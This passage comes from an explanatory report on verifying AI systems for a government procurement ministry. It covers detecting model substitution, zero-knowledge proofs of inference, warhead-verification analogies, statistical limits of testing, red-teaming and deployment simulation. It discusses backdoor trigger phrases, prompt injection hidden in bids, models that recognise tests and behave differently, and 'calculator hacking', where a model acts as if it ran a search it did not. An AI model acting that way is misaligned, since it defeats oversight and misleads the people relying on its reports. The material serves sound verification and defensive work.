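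The test reliably detected hidden instructions that told a model to ignore its safety rules. It was moderately successful at detecting models whose weights had been reduced to 4 bits each. It failed to detect the 8-bit versions of two of the three models, flagging them about 5 per cent of the time, as often as it would flag an honest service.

Even a small difference between an 8-digit copy and the original could matter for promise (a), which concerns actions that should happen less than once in 100,000 purchases. Cai and colleagues found that such compression lowered one large model's score on a general knowledge test only from 78.2 to 77.8 per cent, but a benchmark would not show whether compression had doubled the rate of those actions.

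### When only some answers come from another model

A provider can save money and be harder to catch by sending only some requests to the cheaper model. Cai and colleagues simulated this and applied a test that compares two sets of answers word by word. When 20 per cent of the answers came from a compressed version of the model, the test flagged the service about as often as it would flag one that made no substitutions.

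Honest providers choose settings that they seldom document, such as how much randomness to allow in the choice of words. A test that ignores these settings may accuse a provider that is running the right model. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) adjusted the rank test to allow for this variation. In their trials with 200 short answers, the adjusted test never detected a service that substituted 10 per cent of them.

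Their own method, published in October 2026, uses the fact that a change of settings shifts all the answers together, whereas partial substitution adds a few odd ones. For each answer they calculate

z = Σ(s<sub>t</sub> − H<sub>t</sub>) / √(Σσ<sub>t</sub>²)

where s<sub>t</sub> measures how surprising the reference model finds the word at position t, H<sub>t</sub> is the average surprise to expect there, and σ<sub>t</sub>² is its variance. They first find the randomness setting that brings the scores of the whole batch closest to zero overall. Then they count the answers that still score above 3. Depending on the model and the length of the answers, more than five to eight such answers out of 200 trigger the alarm.

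The false-alarm rate did not exceed 6.9 per cent on any of the 26 honest services. Detection depended heavily on which substitute was used. The table gives the chance of detecting a substitute using 200 longer answers from a service that claimed to run the model Qwen3.8-27B.

| Substitute | 5% of answers substituted | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 94% | 100% | 100% |
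| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside provider | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer's own platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The last row matters most to the ministry because its developer could easily keep running last year's version on its own machines. Doubling the number of answers to 400 didn't help the test detect this. The test also flagged a service that openly adds its own standing instructions, in 79 per cent of audits with short answers and 99 per cent with longer ones. The ministry would welcome that result, since promise (c) covers the instructions too.

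Mei and colleagues, who work for the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tested their method on mixtures they had made themselves. A provider that knew the method might evade it more successfully. Zhu and colleagues warn that an informed provider could defeat their rank test by substituting only where the answer is unlikely to stand out.

### How many answers to sample

Suppose the developer uses a cheaper model for 1 per cent of purchases, and the inspector recognises a substituted answer half the time. Each sampled answer then has a 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 chance of exposing the substitution. The chance of missing it in n answers is 0.995<sup>n</sup>, which falls to 5 per cent when n is about 600. If the inspector recognised only one substituted answer in 20, reaching the same 5 per cent would take about 6,000 answers.

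This assumes that the samples are independent, so that each has the same chance of exposing the substitution regardless of the other results. The assumption fails if the developer substitutes only at busy times, because an inspector who samples 600 answers from a quiet week in March learns nothing about the rush at the end of the budget year. It also fails if the developer can recognise test requests and send them to the approved model. The ministry can avoid both problems by logging every purchase and letting the inspector pick 600 at random at the end of the year, so that nobody can know in advance which ones will be checked.

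The calculation also assumes that the inspector never mistakes a genuine answer for a substituted one. If that happened once in 200 answers, an honest service would produce three suspicious answers in 600, as many as the substitution would. The inspector would then need more than 3,000 answers to distinguish, with similar confidence, an honest service from one that substitutes answers.

A cooperative developer can make its model easier to recognise. Many models now give a short summary of their reasoning with each answer, and *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to identify a model from these summaries. Before the service opens, the auditor secretly assigns each approved model a list of words and trains a small add-on that makes these words slightly more common in its summaries. Later the auditor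 counts the words to check which model is running. The method reliably detected substitutes from another model family or of another size, but heavy rewriting of the summaries can weaken the signal. It also checks only the summary, so if the developer produces the summary and the award decision separately, the approved model could write the summary while another model picks the supplier.

### Proofs that reveal nothing else

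Attestation depends on a manufacturer, and sampling leaves some chance of error. A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics to show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2012) explains the idea with marbles.

Alice has two bags of marbles and wants to convince Bob that they hold the same number without telling him what it is. She prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair, she picks a large random number and puts that many marbles into both buckets. Bob picks nine pairs and checks that the buckets in each pair match. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the tenth pair. Bob counts the marbles in both buckets and accepts her claim if the totals are equal.

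Bob learns almost nothing about the bags, because each total includes a random number he doesn't know. If one bag were three marbles short, Alice could try to hide this by preparing one pair of buckets that differed by three. She would go undetected only if Bob left that pair until last, which has a 1 in 10 chance. If they repeat the procedure, the chance that she goes undetected both times is 1 in 100.

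The developer of an AI system first publishes a cryptographic commitment to the system's weights. With each answer, the developer supplies a proof that the answer came from running those weights on the customer's request. The customer can check the proof without seeing the weights or trusting the chip.

Producing such proofs takes far more computing than producing the answers. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports a test of zkLLM, a proof system for language models, on a model with 7 billion weights. Proving a run on 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) took 33.6 seconds, 341 times as long as the run itself. This single measurement excluded one-off preparation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives 388 seconds for zkLLM on a model of the same size, so published proving times can differ more than tenfold. Proving is even slower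 on ordinary processors. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports nearly nine minutes for 16 tokens on GPT-2 Large, a small model from 2019.

Newer systems produce proofs much faster. According to *Sable* (2026), zkLLM takes about 30 trillionths of a second per weight and token, while Sable takes 0.48 to 0.75, partly because it runs on a better chip. At that speed, a proof for 1,000 tokens from a model with 32 billion weights takes 15 to 24 seconds. Sable does not yet hide the weights. A rival system, FlashProve, does hide them and takes a similar time per weight in use.

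If the ministry's system were that size and each purchase took 40 steps of 1,000 tokens, proving all 200,000 purchases at 20 seconds a step would keep five graphics processors busy all year. Proving 600 randomly chosen purchases would take one processor less than six days. Both figures would be higher for the largest commercial models, which are probably many times bigger. A buyer could reasonably ask for proofs of a sample, but *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes systems of this kind as early-stage infrastructure that can't simply replace ordinary high-volume service.

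Other methods need less computation but give up some secrecy. The lightweight system in the March 2026 paper checks values along one path through the network. The customer can verify the result in about 12 milliseconds, but receives the weights on that path. Researchers are also working on proofs about training, which could eventually support a claim such as "we used only these data". *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports 16 to 131 seconds to prove a sample of 512 tokens, on models with up to 13 billion weights. Large models train on trillions of tokens, so an inspector could check only a tiny fraction this way.

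### Comparing warheads without seeing them

Rival states face a harder version of the ministry's problem. When a state offers a nuclear warhead for dismantling, inspectors want to confirm that it is real, but a detailed measurement would reveal how to build one. Governments had planned to use automatic instruments that measure the object and show only a green or red light, but each side then has to worry that the other has tampered with the electronics.

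Glaser and colleagues proposed a method that never records the secret measurement in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (*Nature*, 2014). *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) describes how an inspection would work. The equipment sends neutrons through the warhead into rows of detectors, where each detected neutron leaves a visible bubble. The bubbles would normally form an image of the inside, but before the inspection the host state secretly loads each detector with the number of bubbles needed to bring its final total to an agreed figure.

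Suppose the target is 1,200 bubbles in each detector. The host preloads 500 bubbles where neutrons passing through a genuine warhead would add 700, and 900 where they would add 300. After a genuine warhead is measured, every detector shows about 1,200 bubbles, so the inspector learns nothing about the design. A fake that lets through different numbers of neutrons would produce counts visibly above or below 1,200.

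The host could preload detectors to suit a fake warhead. To prevent this, the inspector also tests a reference warhead known to be genuine and randomly decides which set of detectors goes with which object. With one reference and one suspect warhead, a host that prepared one honest and one dishonest set has an even chance of getting the assignment it needs. Repeating the test raises the inspectors' confidence, which Glaser (2015) puts at 50 per cent after one round and 95 per cent after five.

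Philippe and colleagues calculate that the chance of evasion in one round, with n objects including the reference, is at most 1/n + β(1 − 1/n), where β is the chance that a mismatch goes unnoticed. For ten objects and β = 0.1, the maximum is 19 per cent. A failed attempt to cheat may also expose some of the design, which gives the host another reason to be honest.

The early studies used computer simulations, in which the method distinguished a complete object from one missing 800 grams of plutonium. Philippe and colleagues then built the apparatus and tested it on aluminium and steel cubes, using seven detectors and one viewing angle. It correctly identified a matching arrangement of cubes and detected arrangements that differed significantly. The experiment showed that the physics works on simple objects, but the method is still far from ready for inspecting real warheads.

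The comparison works only if the reference warhead is genuine. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017), which tested a different method, notes that this is true of every scheme that compares objects with a template. Philippe and colleagues suggest letting the inspectors choose a warhead from a deployed missile, because a state is unlikely to arm its missiles with fakes. Similarly, the ministry should take its reference fingerprint from a model that customers are already using, because a fingerprint from a model the developer prepared for the inspection is less useful.

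### Checking agreements on AI between states

Suppose two states agree that neither will widely deploy a powerful model before it passes certain safety tests. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) say inspectors have to confirm both that each state described its declared AI computing accurately and that no large-scale computing went undeclared.

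For declared work, a state could keep logs and commitments while it trains a model. Inspectors would later rerun randomly chosen stretches of the work on computers that both sides trust and compare the results. Cai and colleagues found that the same model can give different results on different equipment, so the inspectors would have to control or allow for that variation.

Inspectors can look for undeclared work by comparing the computing a data centre could have done with the amount the state declared. If 10,000 chips ran for 90 days, they supplied 900,000 chip-days. If the declared projects account for 700,000, the state has to explain the other 200,000. Power meters could help to show how hard the chips were working. These checks only work on known data centres, so inspectors would also need informants, intelligence and perhaps satellite images to find any others.

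Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of checks, so a state that evades one might still be caught by another. Some layers could start now, but the technical ones need more work.

| Layer | What it would contribute | Present state |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Records of what each chip ran | Some versions are common, but security against a hostile state is unsolved |
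| Taps on the connections between chips | Data to compare with the declared work | Research |
| Power meters and other sensors | An independent estimate of total computing | Research |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Could start soon; effectiveness unclear |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies between accounts | Has precedents; effectiveness unclear |
| National intelligence | Evidence of hidden sites or projects | Exists, but other parties can't easily check it |

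Harack proposes a neutral data centre under the joint control of both sides. A state would run its computations privately on hardware that produces commitments. It would later bring the data to the neutral centre, where the commitments would show whether the data were the originals. Agreed programs would test the data and release only the results. The tests could also stay secret, which matters because a test for knowledge of biological weapons may itself contain such knowledge, and a state that knew the questions could train its model to pass.

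Parts of this already work. Harack describes a demonstration in which Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the nonprofit OpenMined jointly inspected a program and ran it on private data from more than one organisation. He thinks this approach could work at scale today for commercial purposes, but that a system fit for state secrets needs a few more years of work. Baker and colleagues sound more cautious because they assume a state determined to cheat, which they expect could get around the technical layers until research advances substantially.

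*Make Powerful Machines Verifiable*, an online essay, argues that refusing a check amounts to a confession if the check demonstrably reveals nothing a government or company may legitimately keep secret. This is reasonable where such a check exists. But most of the technical layers are unbuilt or untested against a serious opponent, so a state that refuses them today may simply be worried about its secrets. Commenters on the essay also doubt that zero-knowledge proofs can handle the amount of data involved, and point out that a cautious organisation will treat any outside access as a risk. The essay acknowledges that a state could cheat by supplying decoy data, so inspectors would also have to know where the hardware is and where the data came from.

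### What a match leaves open

A perfect match would show that the ministry is running the system that was inspected, but that system could still break both of the developer's other promises. If the inspected system favours one supplier, the ministry's system does too. The inspector still has to find out how the system behaves.

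## What testing from the outside can show

The inspector needs only black-box access to check promise (a), fewer than 1 unauthorised action in 100,000 purchases. Simple statistics show how many purchases the system must make without an unauthorised action to support that figure. The lower the promised rate, the more purchases are needed, so some promises are too strict for anyone to test this way.

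### Counting clean purchases

Suppose the system fails with probability p on each purchase, and one purchase has no influence on another. The chance of getting through a single purchase without a failure is 1 − p, so the chance of getting through n purchases is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. By convention, statisticians rule out a failure rate if a system with that rate would produce such a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest rate that survives is the solution of

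(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so np is about 3 and

p ≈ 3/n

A clean run of 20,000 invented purchases shows only that the rate is probably below 15 in 100,000. Lowering that limit to 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 clean purchases, as many as the ministry makes in a year and a half.

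The 5 per cent is the chance that a system exactly at the limit passes by luck. The chance that this particular system breaks the promise is a different figure, because it also depends on what the inspector had good reason to believe before the test.

If one failure occurs, the inspector can still support the claim with a longer test. The chance of seeing at most one failure is approximately (1 + np)e<sup>−np</sup>, which falls to 5 per cent when np is 4.74, so the test needs 474,000 purchases. The table extends the calculation and adds the chance that a system that keeps the promise will pass.

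| Failures allowed | Purchases needed | Chance of passing at a true rate of 1 in 200,000 | Chance of passing at a true rate of 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 474,000 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 630,000 | 39% | 97% |
| 3 | 775,000 | 46% | 99% |

A system twice as good as promised will usually fail these tests, because Cen and Alur's scheme presumes that the promise is false until the evidence shows otherwise. A developer who expects such a test should either build a system about ten times better than promised or promise less.

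The inspector also has to choose a row of the table before starting. An inspector who plans 300,000 purchases, sees one failure and then runs another 174,000 gives the system a second chance to pass. A system exactly at the limit would then pass about 7.6 per cent of the time instead of 5 per cent.

Inspectors rarely get much time for such tests. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that SecureBio had agreed on five business days to test OpenAI's Astra model before its release but received four, spread over six calendar days. To run 300,000 purchases in six days, an inspector would have to finish about 35 a minute. That is possible with enough computers, but someone still has to check the results.

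### When the count misleads

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, that the test purchases resemble real ones, and that the inspector recognises every failure.

Writing 300,000 different test purchases takes a lot of work, so an inspector might write 300 and run each one 1,000 times with small changes. Suppose the system always oversteps its authority when a supplier's contract expires in the middle of an order, which happens in 1 of 1,000 real purchases. The chance that none of the 300 test purchases includes such a case is 0.999<sup>300</sup>, or 74 per cent, however many times the inspector runs them. The system could then pass with a failure rate 100 times the promised one. For a failure of this kind, the inspector has run only about 300 trials, which can rule out failure rates above about 3/300, or 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

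The choice of purchases matters as much as their number. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that a program has no single reliability, because one user may give it inputs that cause failures and another may not. The same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another. Test cases must therefore be statistically representative of real use. The ministry can achieve this better than most outside testers because it can draw purchases at random from its own records. But those records describe suppliers who had not yet learned how the new system responds, and some will change how they bid once they do. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult for evaluators to learn much from test results beyond the specific settings of the test.

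Checking 300,000 purchases by hand, at ten minutes each, would take one person 50,000 hours, or nearly 30 working years. So the inspector will probably use an automated grader, which may itself be an AI model. If the grader detects only half of the unauthorised actions, the true failure rate could be twice the rate inferred from a clean record, and the inspector would need 600,000 clean purchases to support the same claim. False alarms do less harm than missed violations, because a person can review the flagged purchases but nobody reviews the hundreds of thousands that the grader passed.

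The inspector can measure the grader by slipping in records of purchases that contain known unauthorised actions. If the grader catches all 60 planted failures, then by the 3/n rule it probably misses no more than 3/60, or 5 per cent. But the planted failures need to be as hard to spot as real ones, and the inspector may not know what real ones look like. Grading becomes harder still if the system's work is too advanced for its graders to judge.

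### The argument from aircraft software

Engineers faced the same arithmetic when computers began to control aircraft. Regulators wanted catastrophic failures in civil airliners to happen less than once in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this target is less strict than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure in a single critical system.

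In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to show by testing that a system has only a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system runs for about 10 billion hours on average before it fails, so testers running one copy would wait more than a million years on average to see a single failure. With ten thousand copies running together, they would wait 114 years, and a statistically sound test requires several failures.

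Littlewood and Strigini approach the problem from the other direction. They ask how likely a program is to survive another t hours after t<sub>0</sub> hours without a failure. They assume that failures strike at random at some constant but unknown rate λ. An observer with no opinion about λ gives every value equal weight to begin with. After the clean test, the observer should weight each value in proportion to e<sup>−λt<sub>0</sub></sup>, the chance that a program with that rate would have passed. Averaging the chance of surviving another t hours, e<sup>−λt</sup>, over these weights gives

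t<sub>0</sub> / (t<sub>0</sub> + t)

If the only evidence about a program is that it has run for some time without failing, it has an even chance of running for the same length of time again without failing. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure, for example, has an even chance of running for 1,000 more. An observer would have to watch a billion hours without failure to give the program an even chance of surviving another billion.

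The formula also works for purchases. After 300,000 clean purchases, the chance that the ministry's next 200,000 will also be clean is 300,000/500,000, or 60 per cent. This is consistent with the 3/n rule. An observer with the same starting beliefs would be 95 per cent sure that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000, but a system just below that limit would still fail nearly twice in an average year.

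An observer who already has strong reasons to trust the program can claim more, but Littlewood and Strigini show that much of the final confidence would then come from those reasons rather than from the test. Someone who tests for only 1,000 hours and wants to claim an even chance of a million hours without failure essentially has to believe that claim before the test begins. A good record with similar products doesn't justify that much belief. If all eight systems that a developer built by the same method worked as promised, and the observer had no earlier opinion of the method, the chance that the ninth will too is (8 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 90 per cent. This figure also assumes that the ninth system resembles the others, and there is no accepted way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

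### Testing and repairing

When developers find a failure, they usually repair the program and keep testing, hoping that it will become reliable enough after many repairs. Butler and Finelli applied this idea to a small program from an earlier experiment. The program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after programmers had removed one fault, and on less than 0.1 per cent after they had removed six. If the trend continued, it would become reliable enough for an aircraft after 23 repairs. But each remaining fault causes failures more rarely than the last, and at ten inputs a second, testers would need about 340,000 years to find the twenty-third.

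Littlewood and Strigini saw the same diminishing returns in tests of a military-style command and control system. The estimated average time between failures rose less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054 units of running time, while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. They also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of operation.

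A repair can also add a new fault, and there is no limit to how bad it might be. Retraining a neural network to correct one mistake may alter weights that affect everything else, whereas an engineer repairing conventional software can at least see which lines changed. If the ministry's system fails on purchase 210,000 and the developer retrains it, the cautious course is to restart the count at zero.

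### How far the argument reaches

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that seldom receive inputs and that engineers can test much faster than they run in real use. They calculate that a system with one input a day would need about 1.3 years of testing to show that it met their aircraft standard, if each test took a tenth of a second. The ministry's system has some of this advantage, because a real purchase may wait weeks for bids but a simulated one can run in minutes. Butler and Finelli add that testers must check whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than producing it.

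Computers have since become much faster and cheaper. Two decades later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) write in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that engineers can now simulate very extensive tests. Confidence is then limited by how faithful the simulation is and how trustworthy the method of judging the answers is. They add that the lowest failure rate anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much evidence it is feasible to collect. They reject a common reading of their earlier paper, that this limit is a fixed number such as 1 in 10,000.

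By this standard, promise (a) is demanding but testable. According to the 1993 paper, British guidelines for nuclear plants allowed no one to assume a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 for safety-critical software, and promise (a) is ten times stricter. Plant designers therefore add separate safety mechanisms so that no single program has to be nearly perfect. The ministry could do the same by adding to its payment software a short conventional program that blocks any sum above the limit unless an official has signed. Preventing the most expensive unauthorised action would then no longer depend on the network alone.

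A stricter promise takes much more testing to verify, as self-driving cars show. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for RAND, Kalra and Paddock took the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as their benchmark. They found that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that their death rate is no higher. That figure follows from the 3/n rule. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover the distance. By the time of the report, Google's test fleet had driven itself about 1.3 million miles.

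Real cars will eventually kill someone, so Kalra and Paddock also asked how far they would have to drive before anyone could estimate the death rate to within 20 per cent. That takes about 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving for the same fleet. To measure its system's failure rate with the same precision, the ministry would need 9.6 million purchases, or 48 years' worth, if the true rate was 1 in 100,000. Common failures are much easier to measure. Kalra and Paddock conclude that a few million miles could be enough to test claims about injuries and crashes, provided the cars perform perfectly.

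*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list post from December 2025, objects that the RAND calculation ignores everything about a car except its mileage. Nobody would put a car on the road without many precautions, so it is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence those precautions justify. The objection is fair, but the post concedes that strong claims are still hard to prove. The ministry can use evidence about how the developer built the system to shorten the test, but only to the extent that the evidence is convincing.

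### Random samples and deliberate attacks

So far the inspector has drawn purchases at random. Many AI evaluators instead search for inputs that make the system fail, which they call red-teaming. At the ministry, a red team might write bids with instructions hidden in the small print, forge an official's approval, or invent an emergency to hurry the system past a check. Each trick that works gives the developer a flaw to fix. A skilled team may find a flaw in an afternoon that random sampling would have taken months to find.

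The team still can't say how often the system will fail in use. Suppose 40 of its 5,000 attacks succeed. The success rate is 0.8 per cent, but the ministry's failure rate depends on how often real bidders try similar attacks. If 1 purchase in 10,000 involves an attack of similar quality, the expected failure rate is 0.8 in a million, well within the promise. If one dishonest supplier learns which 40 attacks work and repeats them in every bid, that supplier determines the failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini similarly regarded "stress testing" of ordinary software as more useful for finding faults than for measuring reliability.

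A model's test results can be a poor guide to its behaviour in ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares results on OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a collection of real requests that had made earlier models misbehave, with later results from ordinary use. GPT-5.1 produced disallowed hateful content in response to 15.9 per cent of these prompts, and its successor GPT-5.2 in response to 2.1 per cent. In ordinary use the rate fell only by about half, from 38 to 18 in 100,000 replies. For extremist content, no model failed on any of the prompts, yet the rate in ordinary use rose from 0.8 to 4.6 in 100,000 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

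An inspector can combine the methods by sampling dangerous situations more heavily and then correcting for this in the estimate. Suppose urgent purchases make up 2 per cent of the ministry's total and the inspector is sure that unauthorised actions happen only there. A rate of 1 in 100,000 overall is then 1 in 2,000 among urgent purchases, so 6,000 clean urgent purchases would give the same assurance as 300,000 clean purchases drawn at random from the total. If the inspector is wrong about the other 98 per cent, the test does not establish the overall rate, so some of the sample should come from them too. That part of the sample would still have to be large to rule out a rare failure among the non-urgent purchases.

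### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tested a way to forecast, before a model is released, how often it will misbehave in real use. In this method, which they call deployment simulation, they take conversations that users had with the current model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. An AI grader checks these replies for particular kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of bad replies is the forecast. After the release, the researchers apply the same grader to real conversations with the new model to see how close the forecast came.

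The study used about 1.3 million conversations, with identifying details removed, from four releases of GPT-5 models between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to false claims of having finished a task. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their final forecasts after the release but before they looked at the outcomes. They analysed the earlier releases in hindsight.

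The simulation was good at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. Among the comparable cases in which the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it got the direction right in 12 of 13 (92 per cent), while the Challenging Prompts baseline did so in 7 (54 per cent). The sample is small, and three of the baseline's six misses came from extremist content, where it never recorded a failure and so couldn't predict any change. When the researchers included smaller changes, the gap narrowed, with the simulation right in 20 of 27 cases and the baseline in 16.

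The forecasts also tracked the size of the rates. Across 60 pairs of misbehaviour and release, the correlation between forecast and outcome was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. This is weaker evidence of forecasting skill than it appears, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times more common than others and tend to stay so, and a forecast of no change might also have had a high correlation.

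The researchers made that comparison for GPT-5.4, and the simulation did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay as it was under the previous model (p = 0.66, far above the usual threshold of 0.05). The simulation came closer to the real rate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Where the real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it came closer for 8 of 11, and where the rate had changed less, for only 3 of 9. The method therefore seems most useful when a new model differs from the old one, but the inspector doesn't know in advance when that will be.

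The worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do a sum and behaves as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases in 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. The previous model's rate of 11 would have been a much better guess. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations, they found that most of the large errors came from differences between the test software and the real service. Without these differences, they estimate, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect a mismatch in how the two systems generated replies and have since corrected it. A 20-fold error would ruin a test of promise (a), because a system forecast to fail once in 200,000 purchases could fail once in 10,000.

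The simulation can also find misbehaviour that nobody was looking for. It would have revealed calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. But this is only one example, and the behaviour was fairly common. The researchers calculated that even with about 700,000 conversations, they could reliably notice a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred in at least 2.9 of 100,000 replies, nearly three times the rate in promise (a). The calculation also assumes that their audit never overlooks something that appears ten times or more.

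Replayed conversations are also harder to recognise as tests, which matters because a system may behave differently if it can tell a test from ordinary use. When asked to classify records of its own work as tests or real use, GPT-5.2 labelled between 98.9 and 100 per cent of the records in each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.38 per cent of real conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was close to the rate for real ones. Many of the conventional tests were recognisable because they contained exam-style questions or requests for a file called "solution.py".

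### Replaying the ministry's purchases

OpenAI has the best data for this method but won't give every inspector private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried it with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. They correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 64 per cent of cases. An outsider can learn something from old public data, but not enough to check a promise like the ministry's.

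The ministry is better placed because it can give its inspector its own purchase records. The inspector could replay each of last year's 200,000 purchases up to the arrival of the bids, then let the new system take over. If no run led to an unauthorised action, the 3/n rule would put the rate below 1.5 in 100,000. Running each purchase twice would not fully make up the shortfall, because the second run is not a new case, so the inspector would need another six months of records.

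The system also has to be able to act during the test without spending real money. Williams and colleagues faced a similar problem with coding agents, which change files and send requests to other machines. They had a second AI model imitate the tools' responses, and tried this on about 120,000 work sessions by OpenAI's employees. They showed a judge pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. At first, the judge picked the simulated session as the real one only 11.6 per cent of the time. When the imitating model could consult the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services, this rose to 49.5 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

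However, the judge and the imitator were both based on GPT-5.4, and a different judge might detect things that this one missed. The ministry's inspector would do better to use a copy of the real payment software, disconnected from the bank. Suppliers are harder to copy. A replay contains no supplier answers to questions that the old system didn't send, so a failure that develops over several exchanges may not occur in the test.

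### Triggers that no sample contains

Random sampling finds a failure only if its cause turns up in the sample. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophe that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A replay of 1 million conversations would have about a 10 per cent chance of including it. The ministry makes 10 million purchases in 50 years, so a failure that rare per purchase would occur there, on average, about once in that time.

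Some rare causes are easy to guess. The inspector can set the system's clock to the last week of the budget year, enter a contract worth exactly the spending limit, or submit a bid in a language the ministry rarely sees. Once tests of ordinary purchases have found no problems, the best use of a red team's time is to try combinations of these conditions.

The trigger for a backdoor can be almost impossible to guess. Suppose a dishonest engineer trained the system to approve a contract without the required signature whenever the bid contains a particular ten-word phrase. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10<sup>40</sup> such phrases, and an inspector who tested a million every second would need more than 10<sup>26</sup> years to try them all. The ministry's old records don't help, because no supplier had any reason to use the phrase before the system existed.

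The 3/n rule would still be correct for purchases like those in the sample. But a supplier that knew the phrase could put it in every bid. If it did so in 50 tenders a year, the ministry would have 25 unauthorised actions per 100,000 purchases, even though the system had handled 300,000 purchases without one.

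## Systems that can tell they are being tested

Sometimes the hidden trigger is the test itself. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test, so the cars passed in the laboratory but exceeded the emissions limit on the road.

Researchers at West Virginia University found the difference by fitting portable instruments to three diesel cars and driving them through Californian cities, along highways and up and down hills (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, 2014). Two of the cars also took the official test in a state laboratory, where they emitted at most about half the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. On the road, one of these two emitted 15 to 35 times the limit, depending on the route, and the other 5 to 20 times.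 The road drives should have had an advantage because they began with a warm engine, while the official test includes a cold start, when exhaust is usually dirtier. The report did not name the manufacturers, but the university's news service later identified both cars as Volkswagens (WVU Today, *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles*, 2015).

According to CAFEE (2019), the university's engine research centre, the group that commissioned the work wanted to show European legislators that diesel cars could be clean. The team wasn't looking for fraud. Volkswagen's engineers admitted the deception to California's regulator in September 2015, more than a year after the report. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts the number of cars with the test-detecting software at about 590,000 and reports that they emitted up to 40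 times the limit in normal driving. According to the official notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the software recognised a test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure. A car in a laboratory stands on rollers and follows a fixed schedule of speeds, so together these readings reveal that it is being tested.

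The laboratory readings were accurate, but only for laboratory conditions. A test is evidence about ordinary use only if the system behaves the same way in both.

But a gap between laboratory and road results doesn't prove cheating. The third car kept to the limit on most routes but emitted about ten times as much in the hills. Daniel Carder, one of the researchers, says in WVU Today's *WVU emissions researchers help address automotive industry and regulatory challenges* (2017) that a road result three or four times the laboratory one would not surprise him. Regulators needed an explanation from the company as well as the measurements to establish fraud.

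European officials already knew that laboratory tests understated diesel cars' emissions, and the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/427* (2016) dates their working group on road tests to January 2011. The Commission's *Clean Mobility* reports that cars that met the laboratory limit of 80 milligrams per kilometre emitted 700 to 800 on average in real driving. Since September 2017, new models have also had to pass a road test. Regulators first allowed 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road and later planned to allow 1.43 times, to cover measurement error. Since 2019, national authorities have also had to check cars already in use every year, and independent parties can carry out officially recognised tests. By 2019, the latest diesel cars emitted 20 to 60 milligrams per kilometre on the road.

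### Recognising a test when asked

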